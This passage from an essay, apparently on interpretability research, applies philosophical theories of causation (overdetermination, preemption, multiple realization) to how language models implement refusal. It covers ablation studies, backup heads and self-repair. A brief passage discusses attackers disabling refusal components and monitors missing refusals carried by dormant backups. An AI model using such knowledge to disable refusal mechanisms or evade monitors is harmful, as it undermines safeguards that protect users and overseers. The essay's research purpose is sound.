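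To apply the definitions to the refusal example, give each component the value 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not. Suppose that the prompt activates all four directly, so that none controls another. The equation for the refusal is

R = (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D)

Under the original definition each component is a cause. Setting C to 0, for example, makes the refusal depend on A. Wang and colleagues' minimality test likewise removes a set K before testing the component v.

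Under the modified definition, the other components can only be held at 1, which never helps to stop a refusal. So X is a cause exactly when setting X to 0 stops the refusal and setting any smaller part of X to 0 does not. The causes are therefore the minimal blocking sets {A,C}, {A,D}, {B,C} and {B,D}, and each component is in two of them. The causes are the same if B is active only because A is, and D only because C is, as long as neither route affects the other.

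These causes are not what an interpretability researcher would call mechanisms. {A,C} is a cause even though A and C belong to different routes and do not work together. {A,B} is a complete route to refusal, but it is not a cause, because the model still refuses without it. A researcher can recover the routes from the full list of causes using the duality between blocking sets and sufficient sets.

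The modified definition and the NESS test agree on which individual components matter in a monotonic network whose components are all active and independent. Let v belong to a minimal sufficient set S. Ablating v and everything outside S leaves only S∖{v}, which is not sufficient, so the refusal stops. Ablating only components outside S does not stop it, so any minimal blocking set among the ablated components must include v. The argument also works in reverse, so every component that is part of a cause passes the NESS test.

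The original definition gives a different result if B is inactive on the prompt. The refusal then comes from C and D, since A's route is incomplete without B. But the original definition still counts A as a cause, because it allows a researcher to switch B on and C off, which makes the refusal depend on A.

| Test | Causes when all four are active | Causes when B is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Simple counterfactual test | No single component | C; D |
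| NESS | A; B; C; D | C; D |
| Original Halpern–Pearl | A; B; C; D | A; C; D |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | {A,C}; {A,D}; {B,C}; {B,D} | C; D |

Halpern gives an example in which one person loads a gun that nobody fires, and someone else shoots the prisoner with another gun. Halpern and Pearl's original definition counts loading the unfired gun as a cause of the death, so they revised it in 2005. Similarly, an experiment that activates components the prompt left inactive can show what those components can do, but not that they contributed to the refusal.

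The result can also depend on which variables the model includes. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning and a dropped match each suffice to start a forest fire, and both occur. Under the modified definition, only the pair is a cause. If we add three variables for whether the fire started from lightning alone, the match alone, or both, only "both" is true. With the other two held at "false", removing the lightning prevents the fire, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself. Halpern defends this result by arguing that anyone who includes these variables cares how the fire started, and that it would have started differently without the lightning. A network model with a separate variable for "both routes are active" would likewise make each of the four components a cause.

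Unequal contributions raise another problem. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a whole one. Under the NESS test and the modified definition, Jane is neither a cause nor part of one, because Julie's dose is enough to kill Bob and Jane's is not. But if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, the modified definition would make Jane part of a cause, because Bob would then have survived only if both had given less. Dyrkolbotn finds it strange that Jane's role depends on what Julie could have done instead, and prefers to ask whether each person made a causal contribution.

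Researchers face this problem whenever they choose an ablation method. Suppose one head adds 0.5 to a refusal score, another adds 1, and the model refuses when the score is at least 1. Zero ablation of the larger head stops the refusal, so the smaller head is not part of any minimal blocking set. If the larger head's average output is 0.5, mean ablation of it leaves a score of 1 and the model still refuses. Mean ablation then stops the refusal only if it is applied to both heads (provided the smaller one's average is below 0.5), so the smaller head becomes part of a cause.

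No definition of causation is generally accepted. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, quote L. A. Paul and Ned Hall's 2013 survey, which concluded that there is "no reasonably successful reduction of the causal relation". Vervoort and Nikolaev's own definition fits all the diagrams they studied, but they do not claim it covers every case in the literature. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is a single causal relation to define. On that view, "Is A a cause of the refusal?" has several legitimate readings, and a researcher should state whether A is necessary for the refusal, belongs to a sufficient set, or belongs to a blocking set.

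### Degree of responsibility

All of these definitions sort things into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern add a measure of how close a cause comes to being decisive. If N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a cause, the cause's degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

Something that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In a 6–5 election, each vote for the winner is decisive, so N = 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so N = 5 and each vote has a degree of 1/6.

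In the refusal example with all four components active, ablating either C or D makes the refusal depend on A. One ablation is enough, so N is 1 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/2, as it is for the other three components. If a network has exactly k minimal sufficient sets, all disjoint, then disabling all but one takes k − 1 ablations, so each component in these sets has a degree of responsibility of 1/k. Here k is also the size of the smallest minimal blocking set that contains the component.

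The measure indicates how well a behaviour withstands damage. Chockler and Halpern point out that a system in which three states each have a degree of 1/3 for some requirement can survive the failure of any two. How well a refusal withstands damage depends on the highest degree in the network, because a component with a degree of 1 can stop the refusal by failing, however redundant everything else is.

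A component's degree depends only on the size of the smallest blocking set that contains it, so it ignores how many blocking sets the component belongs to. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three participants in which the responsible groups are {1,3} and {2,3}. All three participants have a degree of 1/2, although participant 3 belongs to both groups. The same structure would arise in a network if head 3 could produce a refusal alone, while heads 1 and 2 could do so only together. The paper's alternative uses the Shapley value, which averages a participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could be added to a group. If the heads are ablated one at a time in a random order, removing head 3 stops the refusal two-thirds of the time, and removing head 1 or head 2 does so one-sixth of the time each.

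Computing either measure requires experiments on combinations of components. An estimate based on single ablations would give all three heads a score of zero.

### Why single ablations miss these causes

Mueller describes how this can happen in a network without exact yes/no gates. Two neurons increase the activation of a later neuron, B, and either can bring it close to its maximum. Ablating one hardly changes B, because the other keeps it near the maximum. Suppose B's output follows the logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), x starts at −3, and each active neuron adds 6. B's output is about 0.05 with neither neuron, 0.95 with one and 0.9999 with both. Ablating either neuron lowers the output by only about 0.05, while ablating both lowers it by 0.95. A search that keeps only components with an effect above 0.1 would discard both.

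The two neurons can have different functions. Mueller imagines one that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help the model predict a country's name. Their effects might be almost identical on a narrow set of questions, but more varied data or a different measure of the output could distinguish them.

One objection is that these puzzles assume yes/no causes, whereas effects in a network are graded. Lewis revised his theory in 2000 to include influence on how an effect occurs, and a component that shifts a logit slightly has that kind of influence. Mueller replies that when several components push B towards similar values, it is still hard to find them all by intervening on one at a time. Researchers also usually turn graded effects into a yes/no list by choosing a cut-off for inclusion in the circuit. In the logistic example, both neurons have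 measurable effects, but a cut-off of 0.1 excludes them.

Mueller argues that the components a search misses may not be random, in answer to another objection, that missing a few is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will tend to miss the more redundant kinds. This bias would be serious for safety research if refusal were one of them.

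Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Pruning and distillation can make a model smaller with little loss of performance, which shows that models contain plenty of redundancy. But when several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each remains detectable. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues later found in GPT-2 small come closer to simultaneous overdetermination, but the experiment does not establish that both senders were fully active beforehand.

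### Every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests every subset of selected groups of MLP neurons in several language models. This is feasible for a group of 12 neurons, which has only 4,096 subsets. The paper starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which Qwen3-32B correctly answered a riddle about Scar, the villain of The Lion King. With 18 selected neurons removed, the model answered "Simba", and its probability for "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. This shows that the selected group matters, but not how many of its neurons must be removed to change the answer, or whether removing other neurons would also change it.

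Yavuz worked with smaller models and different neurons. Each group consisted of the six neurons with the largest measured individual effects and the next six as ranked by a gradient-based estimate. The interventions changed activations only at the last token of the prompt. The outcome measure was the margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative. An answer "flips" when the margin falls below zero.

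#### Capital cities

Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons left it almost unchanged. The effects of the selected neurons were almost perfectly additive, and the results held for rephrased questions and ten new ones. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons help the model to answer.

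But when Yavuz resampled the same activations, replacing them with their values from other capital questions, the margin barely moved. The activations were nearly constant across the questions, with a size of about 2.5 and a typical difference from their average of 0.12. Zero ablation had removed a constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital. The comparison with random neurons had not revealed this.

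In eight of the ten questions, disjoint subsets could each produce at least half of the group's full effect. This does not make the answer overdetermined, because even the whole group reduced the margin by only about a quarter. Mueller described additive effects like these as the usual case, in which every neuron has a measurable share.

#### Two-step questions

The other experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" The model has to get from the Eiffel Tower to France, which Yavuz calls the bridge, and then to Paris. Yavuz used only questions for which the model answered both steps and the combined question correctly by a sufficient margin. Of 20 questions, this left 11 for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz then ran the combined question with the activations of 12 neurons patched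 in from a run on the first step alone. For the Lion King question, the patched activations came from "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Simba.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching all 12 neurons flips the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| The generated answer starts with the bridge | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Patching 12 random neurons flips the answer | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
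| Size of the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Disjoint subsets each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The last two rows cover only the 28 questions that the full group flips. For 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference from the correct answer to the bridge.

Disjoint flipping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen3-1.7B and presents the link as exploratory. Questions with small margins may also differ in other ways.

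This link is expected if the neurons' effects roughly add up. For example, 12 neurons that together lower the margin by 6 logits might split into two halves that each lower it by 3. Either half alone would then flip an answer with a margin of 2, but it would take both to flip one with a margin of 5. The actual effects were close to additive, although a subset's effect was on average about a fifth smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects. The number of alternatives a researcher finds therefore depends on how close the model already was to changing its answer, as well as on how its neurons are organised.

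The effects were fairly specific to each question. They carried over well to rephrasings, but the same neurons had little effect on other two-step questions, even when patched from the matching first step. But patching a group with activations from a *different* two-step question also lowered the margin by 85% to 92% on average, compared with 152% to 189% for the matching first-step question. Much of the change may therefore come from disrupting the correct answer, which requires no information about the bridge.

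The study is small, with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and one random comparison group per question. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the margin and did not check them by generating answers. The four small subsets of Qwen3-1.7B that Yavuz did check this way, on the Lion King question, had two neurons in common. A more serious limitation for studying redundancy is that the selection favoured neurons that matter individually. A fully overdetermining neuron has no individual effect, so the search could easily have missed the clearest cases.

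The disjoint subsets are sufficient sets only for the new answer, "Simba". For the original answer, "Scar", they are blocking sets, since overwriting any one of them stops the model from preferring it. As with {A,C} and {B,D} in the four-component network, finding disjoint blocking sets is not evidence of redundancy, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had two ways of arriving at "Scar". It does show overdetermination of the new answer, because patching all 12 neurons can put two disjoint subsets in place at once, either of which would have been enough. This is a real example of overdetermination in a language model, although it was created by the patching.

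The same 4,096 results could help to test whether two separate sets of neurons each produced the original answer redundantly. Evidence for this would be two disjoint subsets, each of which preserves the answer when the other neurons in the group are patched. The published figures already count against this in 8 of the 28 cases, where patching a single neuron flips the answer. Assuming that patching more neurons does not reverse the flip, every subset that preserves the answer must include that neuron, so no two of them can be disjoint. If one of the other 20 cases did have two disjoint preserving subsets, it would still be unclear whether both were producing the answer before patching or one started producing it only when the other was overwritten.

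## Backup components and preemption

In the four-component network, both routes to refusal were active at once. In what philosophers call preemption, one route produces the refusal and blocks the other while it does so. Ablating any single component still doesn't prevent the refusal, but now only one route is responsible for it.

### Early preemption, late preemption and trumping

In early preemption, the cause that produces the effect also stops a backup process that would otherwise have produced it. Vervoort and Nikolaev list it among the most discussed cases in recent work on causation. In the usual diagram, neuron c fires and makes d fire, which makes e fire. A second neuron, a, also fires and would have made b fire, but c inhibits b. If c had not fired, b would have fired and made e fire anyway.

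In late preemption, the rival cause fails only because the effect has already happened. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at the bottle, but this time Suzy's arrives first. Nothing interferes with Billy's rock, yet the bottle has already shattered when it gets there. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the accepted verdict that Suzy's rock is a cause of the shattering and Billy's is not.

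Jonathan Schaffer added a disputed kind of preemption in *Trumping Preemption* (2000). A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank, advance. They also hear the sergeant's order, and nothing cuts it off, but Schaffer holds that only the major's order caused the advance. Others consider this ordinary overdetermination.

In each of these cases, the effect does not depend on the preempting cause. Philosophers still count the preempting cause as the cause because its process ran to completion and the backup's did not (or, in trumping, because it determined the effect and the backup did not). Lewis's chains of dependence give this result for early preemption. By the time d fires, b is already inhibited, so e depends on d, and d depends on c. Late preemption has no such chain, because Billy's rock could still produce the effect until the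 moment of impact.

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) discusses a natural remedy, which is to ask whether the effect would depend on the cause if we ignored the backup process. Halpern's modified definition does this by holding other variables at their actual values. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies it to a woman whom a lender rejects because of her gender, and who would otherwise have failed the credit check. If she had been a man, she would have failed the check and still been rejected. But she did not actually fail a check, and if we hold that fact fixed, she would have got the loan as a man, so her gender was a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes her credit score a cause.

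### A refusal network with a suppressed route

Let the harmful prompt activate A, B and C directly, and let A and B together suppress D:

D = ¬(A ∧ B)

R = (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D)

In the intact run A, B and C are 1, D is 0, and the network refuses.

| Intervention | A | B | C | D | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Ablate A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Ablate A, hold D at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
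| Ablate C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Ablating A activates D, which completes the other route to refusal. If we hold D at its actual value of 0, that route stays blocked and the refusal depends on A. So A is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B. C is not a cause, because A and B produce the refusal without it whatever else we hold fixed. Nor is C part of a larger cause, because any set whose removal stops the refusal must include A or B, and each of those is already a cause alone.

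As in Niels and Iván's example, we can't tell from the sufficient and blocking sets that one route is held back, because they are the same here as in the original network. The difference is that D is inactive in the intact run and becomes active when A or B is ablated. Dyrkolbotn proposes a "principle of presumption", roughly that we should regard a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was. Here the evidence would be a record of D's activation before and after the ablation.

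Within a single pass through a transformer, a suppressed backup is a case of early preemption, because a component can influence only those in later layers. Late preemption could arise over the course of a reply. For example, if a model says "I'm sorry" and stops, a mechanism that would have cut off a harmful answer in its third sentence never takes effect.

### Direct and total effects

Researchers can measure compensation by ablating a component twice, once with later components free to respond and once with them frozen at their values from the intact run. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call the change in the output a total effect when the rest of the network is free and a direct effect when it is frozen. The gap between them is the compensation:

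compensation = total effect − direct effect

In the network above, ablating A with D frozen takes R from 1 to 0, a direct effect of −1. With D free, the total effect is 0, so the compensation is 1. In a language model, the effects are usually changes in a logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can estimate the direct effect from the head's output alone if they keep the model's final rescaling step fixed.

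Measuring the direct effect holds D at its actual value, as a test for preemption requires, but it also freezes everything else, including components through which the ablated one normally works. If B acted on A's output, freezing B would hide A's contribution. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. A test for preemption in an early component should freeze only the suspected backup and leave the rest free.

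### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first well-known case came from GPT-2 small in 2022. Three "name mover" heads copy the recipient's name to the output in the drink-giving sentences. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to write the right name, and the researchers labelled the eight with the largest direct influence "backup name movers". These eight behaved differently from one another in normal running, with four acting much like name movers, two attending equally to both names, and two favouring the wrong one.

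Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to work without them. The 2023 study counts against dropout as a general explanation, because its model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, also compensated for missing parts even though its developers had trained it without dropout.

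McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation on each layer in turn, over 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention in layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers also changed. They normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that answer was gone. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. (The paper's figure of 92%, for layer 23 of 32, is the share of variance that compensation explains, not the share of the output that it restores.)

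In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text rather than narrow tasks. They found that many later layers compensated for the missing head, which they called "self-repair". On average this offset only part of the ablation's effect, but for the same head it could range from almost none of the effect on some words to more than all of it on others.

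### What restores the output

Self-repair sounds like a single process, but Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to causes that involve no backup at all.

One is the rescaling step before the logits, LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation, and no other component changes, then

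change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

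Another cause is that later components stop counteracting the ablated one. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often accounted for much of it. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most important neuron made up at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

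Neither process is preemption, which requires a second route that could have produced the behaviour but that the working route prevented from doing so. An opposing neuron is not a route to the behaviour, and rescaling only amplifies the remaining routes.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the three contributions on the same name-completion task. They ablated ten of the heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, and the model recovered 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from other heads and MLP layers contributing more, 0.32 from weaker suppression, and the rest from rescaling. So a bit more than half of the compensation could have involved backups.

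The amount of compensation also changed with model size. Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each of six Pythia models, which share the same training data. The 410-million-parameter model made up about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The 12-billion-parameter model left about 0.38 of the loss uncompensated. The larger model had less suppression to release (0.2 logits against 1.1), and its other attention heads responded less. In a comparison at a somewhat larger loss, these heads offset about 80% of the loss that remained after suppression was released in the smallest model, and about 9% in the largest. These results cover one task in fairly small models, but they are a reason not to assume that large chat models have backups as strong as those in GPT-2 small.

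### Recruiting a backup or releasing a brake

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) challenges the idea that ablation recruits backups, arguing that what looks like repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. The paper tests this by gradually changing a component's signal. If a backup switches on, its output should stay flat until the signal drops below some level and then jump, whereas the output of a component that always responds in proportion to the signal should change along a straight line.

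They measured the signal by a "dose" λ, which is 1 in the intact run, 0 when the signal favours neither answer, and −1 when it takes its value from a matched prompt with the opposite answer. A later component's contribution E then follows

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is what it contributes at the neutral dose and γ is its response to the signal. If γ is negative, the component contributes more to the right answer as the signal weakens. In four chat models judging statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later directions tested had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. In GPT-2 small, the researchers varied two of the name movers. Seven of the ten heads within reach followed the line, including five backup name movers, and all seven had a negative γ.

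This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least within the range of doses tested, but weaker evidence that backups are brakes. A negative γ fits a head that opposes the answer less as the signal fades, but it fits equally well a head that already helps and then helps more. The largest response by far came from a head already known to suppress the predicted name, which supports the brake account. However, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the eight backup name movers together contributed +0.57 logits to the right name in the intact model and +1.68 once the three name movers were removed. These figures measure direct contribution, whereas Ahmad and colleagues measured total effects. They suggest that the backups were already helping before the name movers were removed, at about a third of their later strength.

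The classic cases of preemption are all-or-nothing, so this case fits them awkwardly. It is most naturally described as a mixture of overdetermination and preemption. In the intact run, the backups make a minor contribution alongside the name movers, which is overdetermination, and the name movers preempt the backups' further contribution of 1.11 logits. Preemption does not require the inhibition to be total or the release to be sudden.

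Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups' extra contribution matters. Removing the name movers reduced the margin between the two names from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also froze the backups at their outputs from the intact run, the margin fell by a further 0.57. This test, the same as ablating A while holding D fixed in the refusal network, shows that the backups' response sustains the answer. The fall is about half of the 1.11 logits that the backups had gained, presumably because other components adjusted in turn.

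### Is self-repair an artefact of ablation?

Ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce and that training did not prepare it for. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repair themselves on purpose, but the rescaling result made them more cautious. They warn that many apparent cases of self-repair may be by-products of pushing a model outside its normal range. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the words where the head mattered most, zero ablation shrank the residual stream every time and resample ablation did so about 91% of the time.

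Later experiments suggest this is only part of the explanation. When Gong and colleagues kept the rescaling fixed at its normal values, the backups retained about 80% of their growth in importance. They also searched 5,000 random trios of heads for ones whose removal did similar damage to removing the name movers. Removing these trios did not expose the backups, so the response depends on which heads are removed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an image model, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed and not on the size of the disturbance. Gupta and colleagues saw compensation even when they left the retrieval heads running and only stored their weights at low precision. In the smallest Pythia model, ten such heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54.

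Something like compensation occurs even without intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just written. The cancellation grew when they amplified the earlier layer's output and shrank when they reduced it. When they removed that output entirely, the next layer's contribution turned positive and partly replaced it, most strongly in early layers. If the next layer had only stopped cancelling, it would not have replaced any of the missing output. Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal is an unnatural state and that a separate process may be responsible.

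The response to ablation is therefore real, but repair may not be its purpose. McGrath and colleagues point out that robustness to ablation seems useless to a model that will never undergo it, and conjecture that training occasionally breaks components. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) links the Hydra effect in toy models to hierarchical structure in the training data. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers each refine a running estimate. If an early head does not perform its function, the signal that triggers that function stays in the residual stream, and a later head with the same ability responds to it. In support, they found that backup name movers begin copying names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. However, some basic kinds of head appear to have no backup, which counts against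 this explanation.

### Gene knockouts and null results

Biologists ran into the same problem when they disabled a gene and the organism turned out normal. Anders Strand and Gry Oftedal, in *Functional Stability and Systems Level Causation* (2009), used these knockouts to argue for causation at a higher level. A trait may depend on the state of a system of genes without depending on any single gene in it. Similarly, R in the refusal network depends on whether at least one route is complete, but not on A or C individually.

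Sandra Mitchell drew a different lesson in *Exporting Causal Knowledge in Evolutionary and Developmental Biology* (2008). She challenged modularity, a condition that James Woodward places on causal models, most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003). A model is modular if intervening on one variable replaces only that variable's equation. If knocking out a gene makes the remaining genes reorganise, the experiment may show how the altered network works rather than how the normal one did.

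Part of this worry has a clear answer for a trained language model, because ablation does not change the weights, so every other component computes the same function as before. Ablating A changes D's value from 0 to 1 but does not change its equation, D = ¬(A ∧ B). Modularity fails only relative to an incomplete causal model. A researcher whose diagram omits the inhibition of D will see D's behaviour change for no apparent reason and may conclude that the network has rewired itself. Organisms are harder to judge because their development can change the connections between components.

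A model that refuses just as before without component A may still have used it, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) also points out. Freezing D narrows down the possibilities:

| Role of A in the intact run | Ablate A | Ablate A with D frozen | D's activity when A is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refusal persists | Refusal persists | Unchanged |
| Part of one of two active routes | Refusal persists | Refusal persists | Unchanged |
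| Part of a route that suppresses D | Refusal persists | Refusal stops | Rises |

Freezing the other components while ablating A exposes preemption, but it cannot distinguish an irrelevant component from a symmetrically overdetermining one. To tell these apart, the researcher has to ablate A together with components of the other route. A null result from ablating A alone shows only that this refusal did not depend on A under this ablation, when the other components could respond.

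The test also requires the researcher to suspect D already. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to a useless component on every measure that examines one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the known components present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. In the refusal network, ablating D does nothing at first but stops the refusal once A is gone. In GPT-2 small, this ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The evidence from elsewhere is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

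### Does a backup belong to the mechanism?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that has the effect in the intact network or with the parts that compensate when that layer is removed, and suggest that theories of actual causation might help. For the refusal network, these theories imply that A and B caused the refusal and that C and D did not. An explanation of why the model refused this prompt should therefore leave out the backup.

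An explanation of why the model *still* refuses after an attacker disables A must include C and D. Wang and colleagues made this second question part of the definition of a circuit through their completeness test, so they counted the backup name movers among their 26 heads. Gong and colleagues started from a circuit without backups and added the eight heads that their method ranked highest. This reduced the mismatch between the circuit's and the model's responses to losing the name movers from 0.47 to 0.24.

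"The mechanism of refusal" can mean the components that produced a refusal or the components that would keep the model refusing under interference. A dormant backup belongs only to the second group. If A and B normally produce refusals and C and D are dormant backups, a monitor that reads A and B would work in ordinary use but miss a refusal that came through C and D. An attacker who knew only about A and B would disable them, and the model would still refuse. Partly active backups, like those in GPT-2 small, belong to both groups, though they explain less of the model's ordinary behaviour than of its robustness.

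## Multiple realization and when two structures are the same mechanism

The four-component network has two routes to refusal, {A,B} and {C,D}, and so far they have counted as two because they share no components. But if A and C respond to the same words and write the same vector, the network arguably has one mechanism that is present twice. If A instead responds to violent vocabulary and C to signs of the user's intent, it seems better to speak of two mechanisms. The distinction matters because findings about {A,B} will hold for {C,D} only if the two pairs work in the same way. Philosophers of mind have debated the same question since the 1960s under the name of multiple realization.

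### Pain in humans and octopuses

Mind-brain identity theorists held that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state, as water is identical to H₂O. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that one kind of mental state can have many realizers, meaning physical states that amount to that mental state in different creatures. Humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain. If the identity theory were true, they would have to share a physical-chemical state that occurs exactly when they are in pain. Their nervous systems differ so much that Putnam thought this almost certainly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

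- Some mental kinds can have realizers of several distinct physical kinds.
- A mental kind with several such realizers is not identical to any one of them.
- So some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in 1974. He accepted that every individual pain (a "token") is a physical event, but denied that pain in general (a "type") corresponds to one kind of physical event. To derive a psychological law about pain from physics, a scientist would have to replace "pain" with a long list of alternatives (this brain state, or that one, or some state of a silicon chip). Fodor thought it very unlikely that such a list would appear in any law of physics.

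Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example of what a purely physical account would miss. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian saw and intends can predict that the next digit will be 1. An account in terms of neurons and muscles would need a separate explanation for each of the many ways of noticing a crash and dialling a number.

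These examples compare different creatures or occasions, but Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that a mental state might have several realizers in one person, even at a single moment. Two routes to refusal that are active on the same prompt would be an example if they were of different types. If they are copies, the network contains two tokens of one type, which is redundancy without multiple realization.

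### Jade, temperature and mismatched detail

Jaegwon Kim agreed in 1992 that mental kinds might have many realizers, but thought this made them poor kinds for science. His example was jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If geologists had tested only jadeite, their results would be no evidence about nephrite, so they would not support a generalisation about all jade. Kim argued that pain would be in the same position if its realizers had nothing physical in common, because each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its realizer, and science groups things by their causal powers.

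The jade problem could easily arise in safety testing. Suppose 500 test prompts all trigger refusals through {A,B}, and the developer finds that the model still refuses when the prompts are paraphrased. If {C,D} works differently, the tests provide no evidence about refusals produced through {C,D}, even though the replies look alike.

Kim's answer was to explain each realizer separately, which he called local reduction. Other philosophers pointed to temperature as a precedent. In a gas, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, the definition differs because the molecules can only vibrate in place. Even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Physicists still regard temperature as successfully explained. Researchers could likewise explain refusal fully with one account of {A,B} and another of {C,D}.

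William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale suspected in 1999 that much apparent multiple realization comes from describing mental states in less detail than brains. Philosophers describe pain coarsely enough that a human and an octopus can share it, but they treat small differences between brains as differences in kind. Bechtel and Mundale argued that mental and neural kinds match across species when both are described in equal detail. They pointed out that neuroscientists have made good progress on vision by assuming that different species share mechanisms.

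Interpretability researchers can easily create the same mismatch. If they describe the behaviour as "refuses" and the mechanism as "head 14 in layer 9", any two circuits will count as different realizers. Finer descriptions of the behaviour, such as "refuses requests for weapons instructions", might divide refusal into several functions, each with one mechanism.

In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) reply that the success of neuroscience is compatible with multiple realization. People can play chess with carved pieces, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. Someone who did not know the rules could learn from a carved set that the eight identical front-row pieces form a group, which coconuts would not reveal. Studying one realizer of refusal can likewise help researchers understand that function, even if it has other realizers.

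### Which differences count

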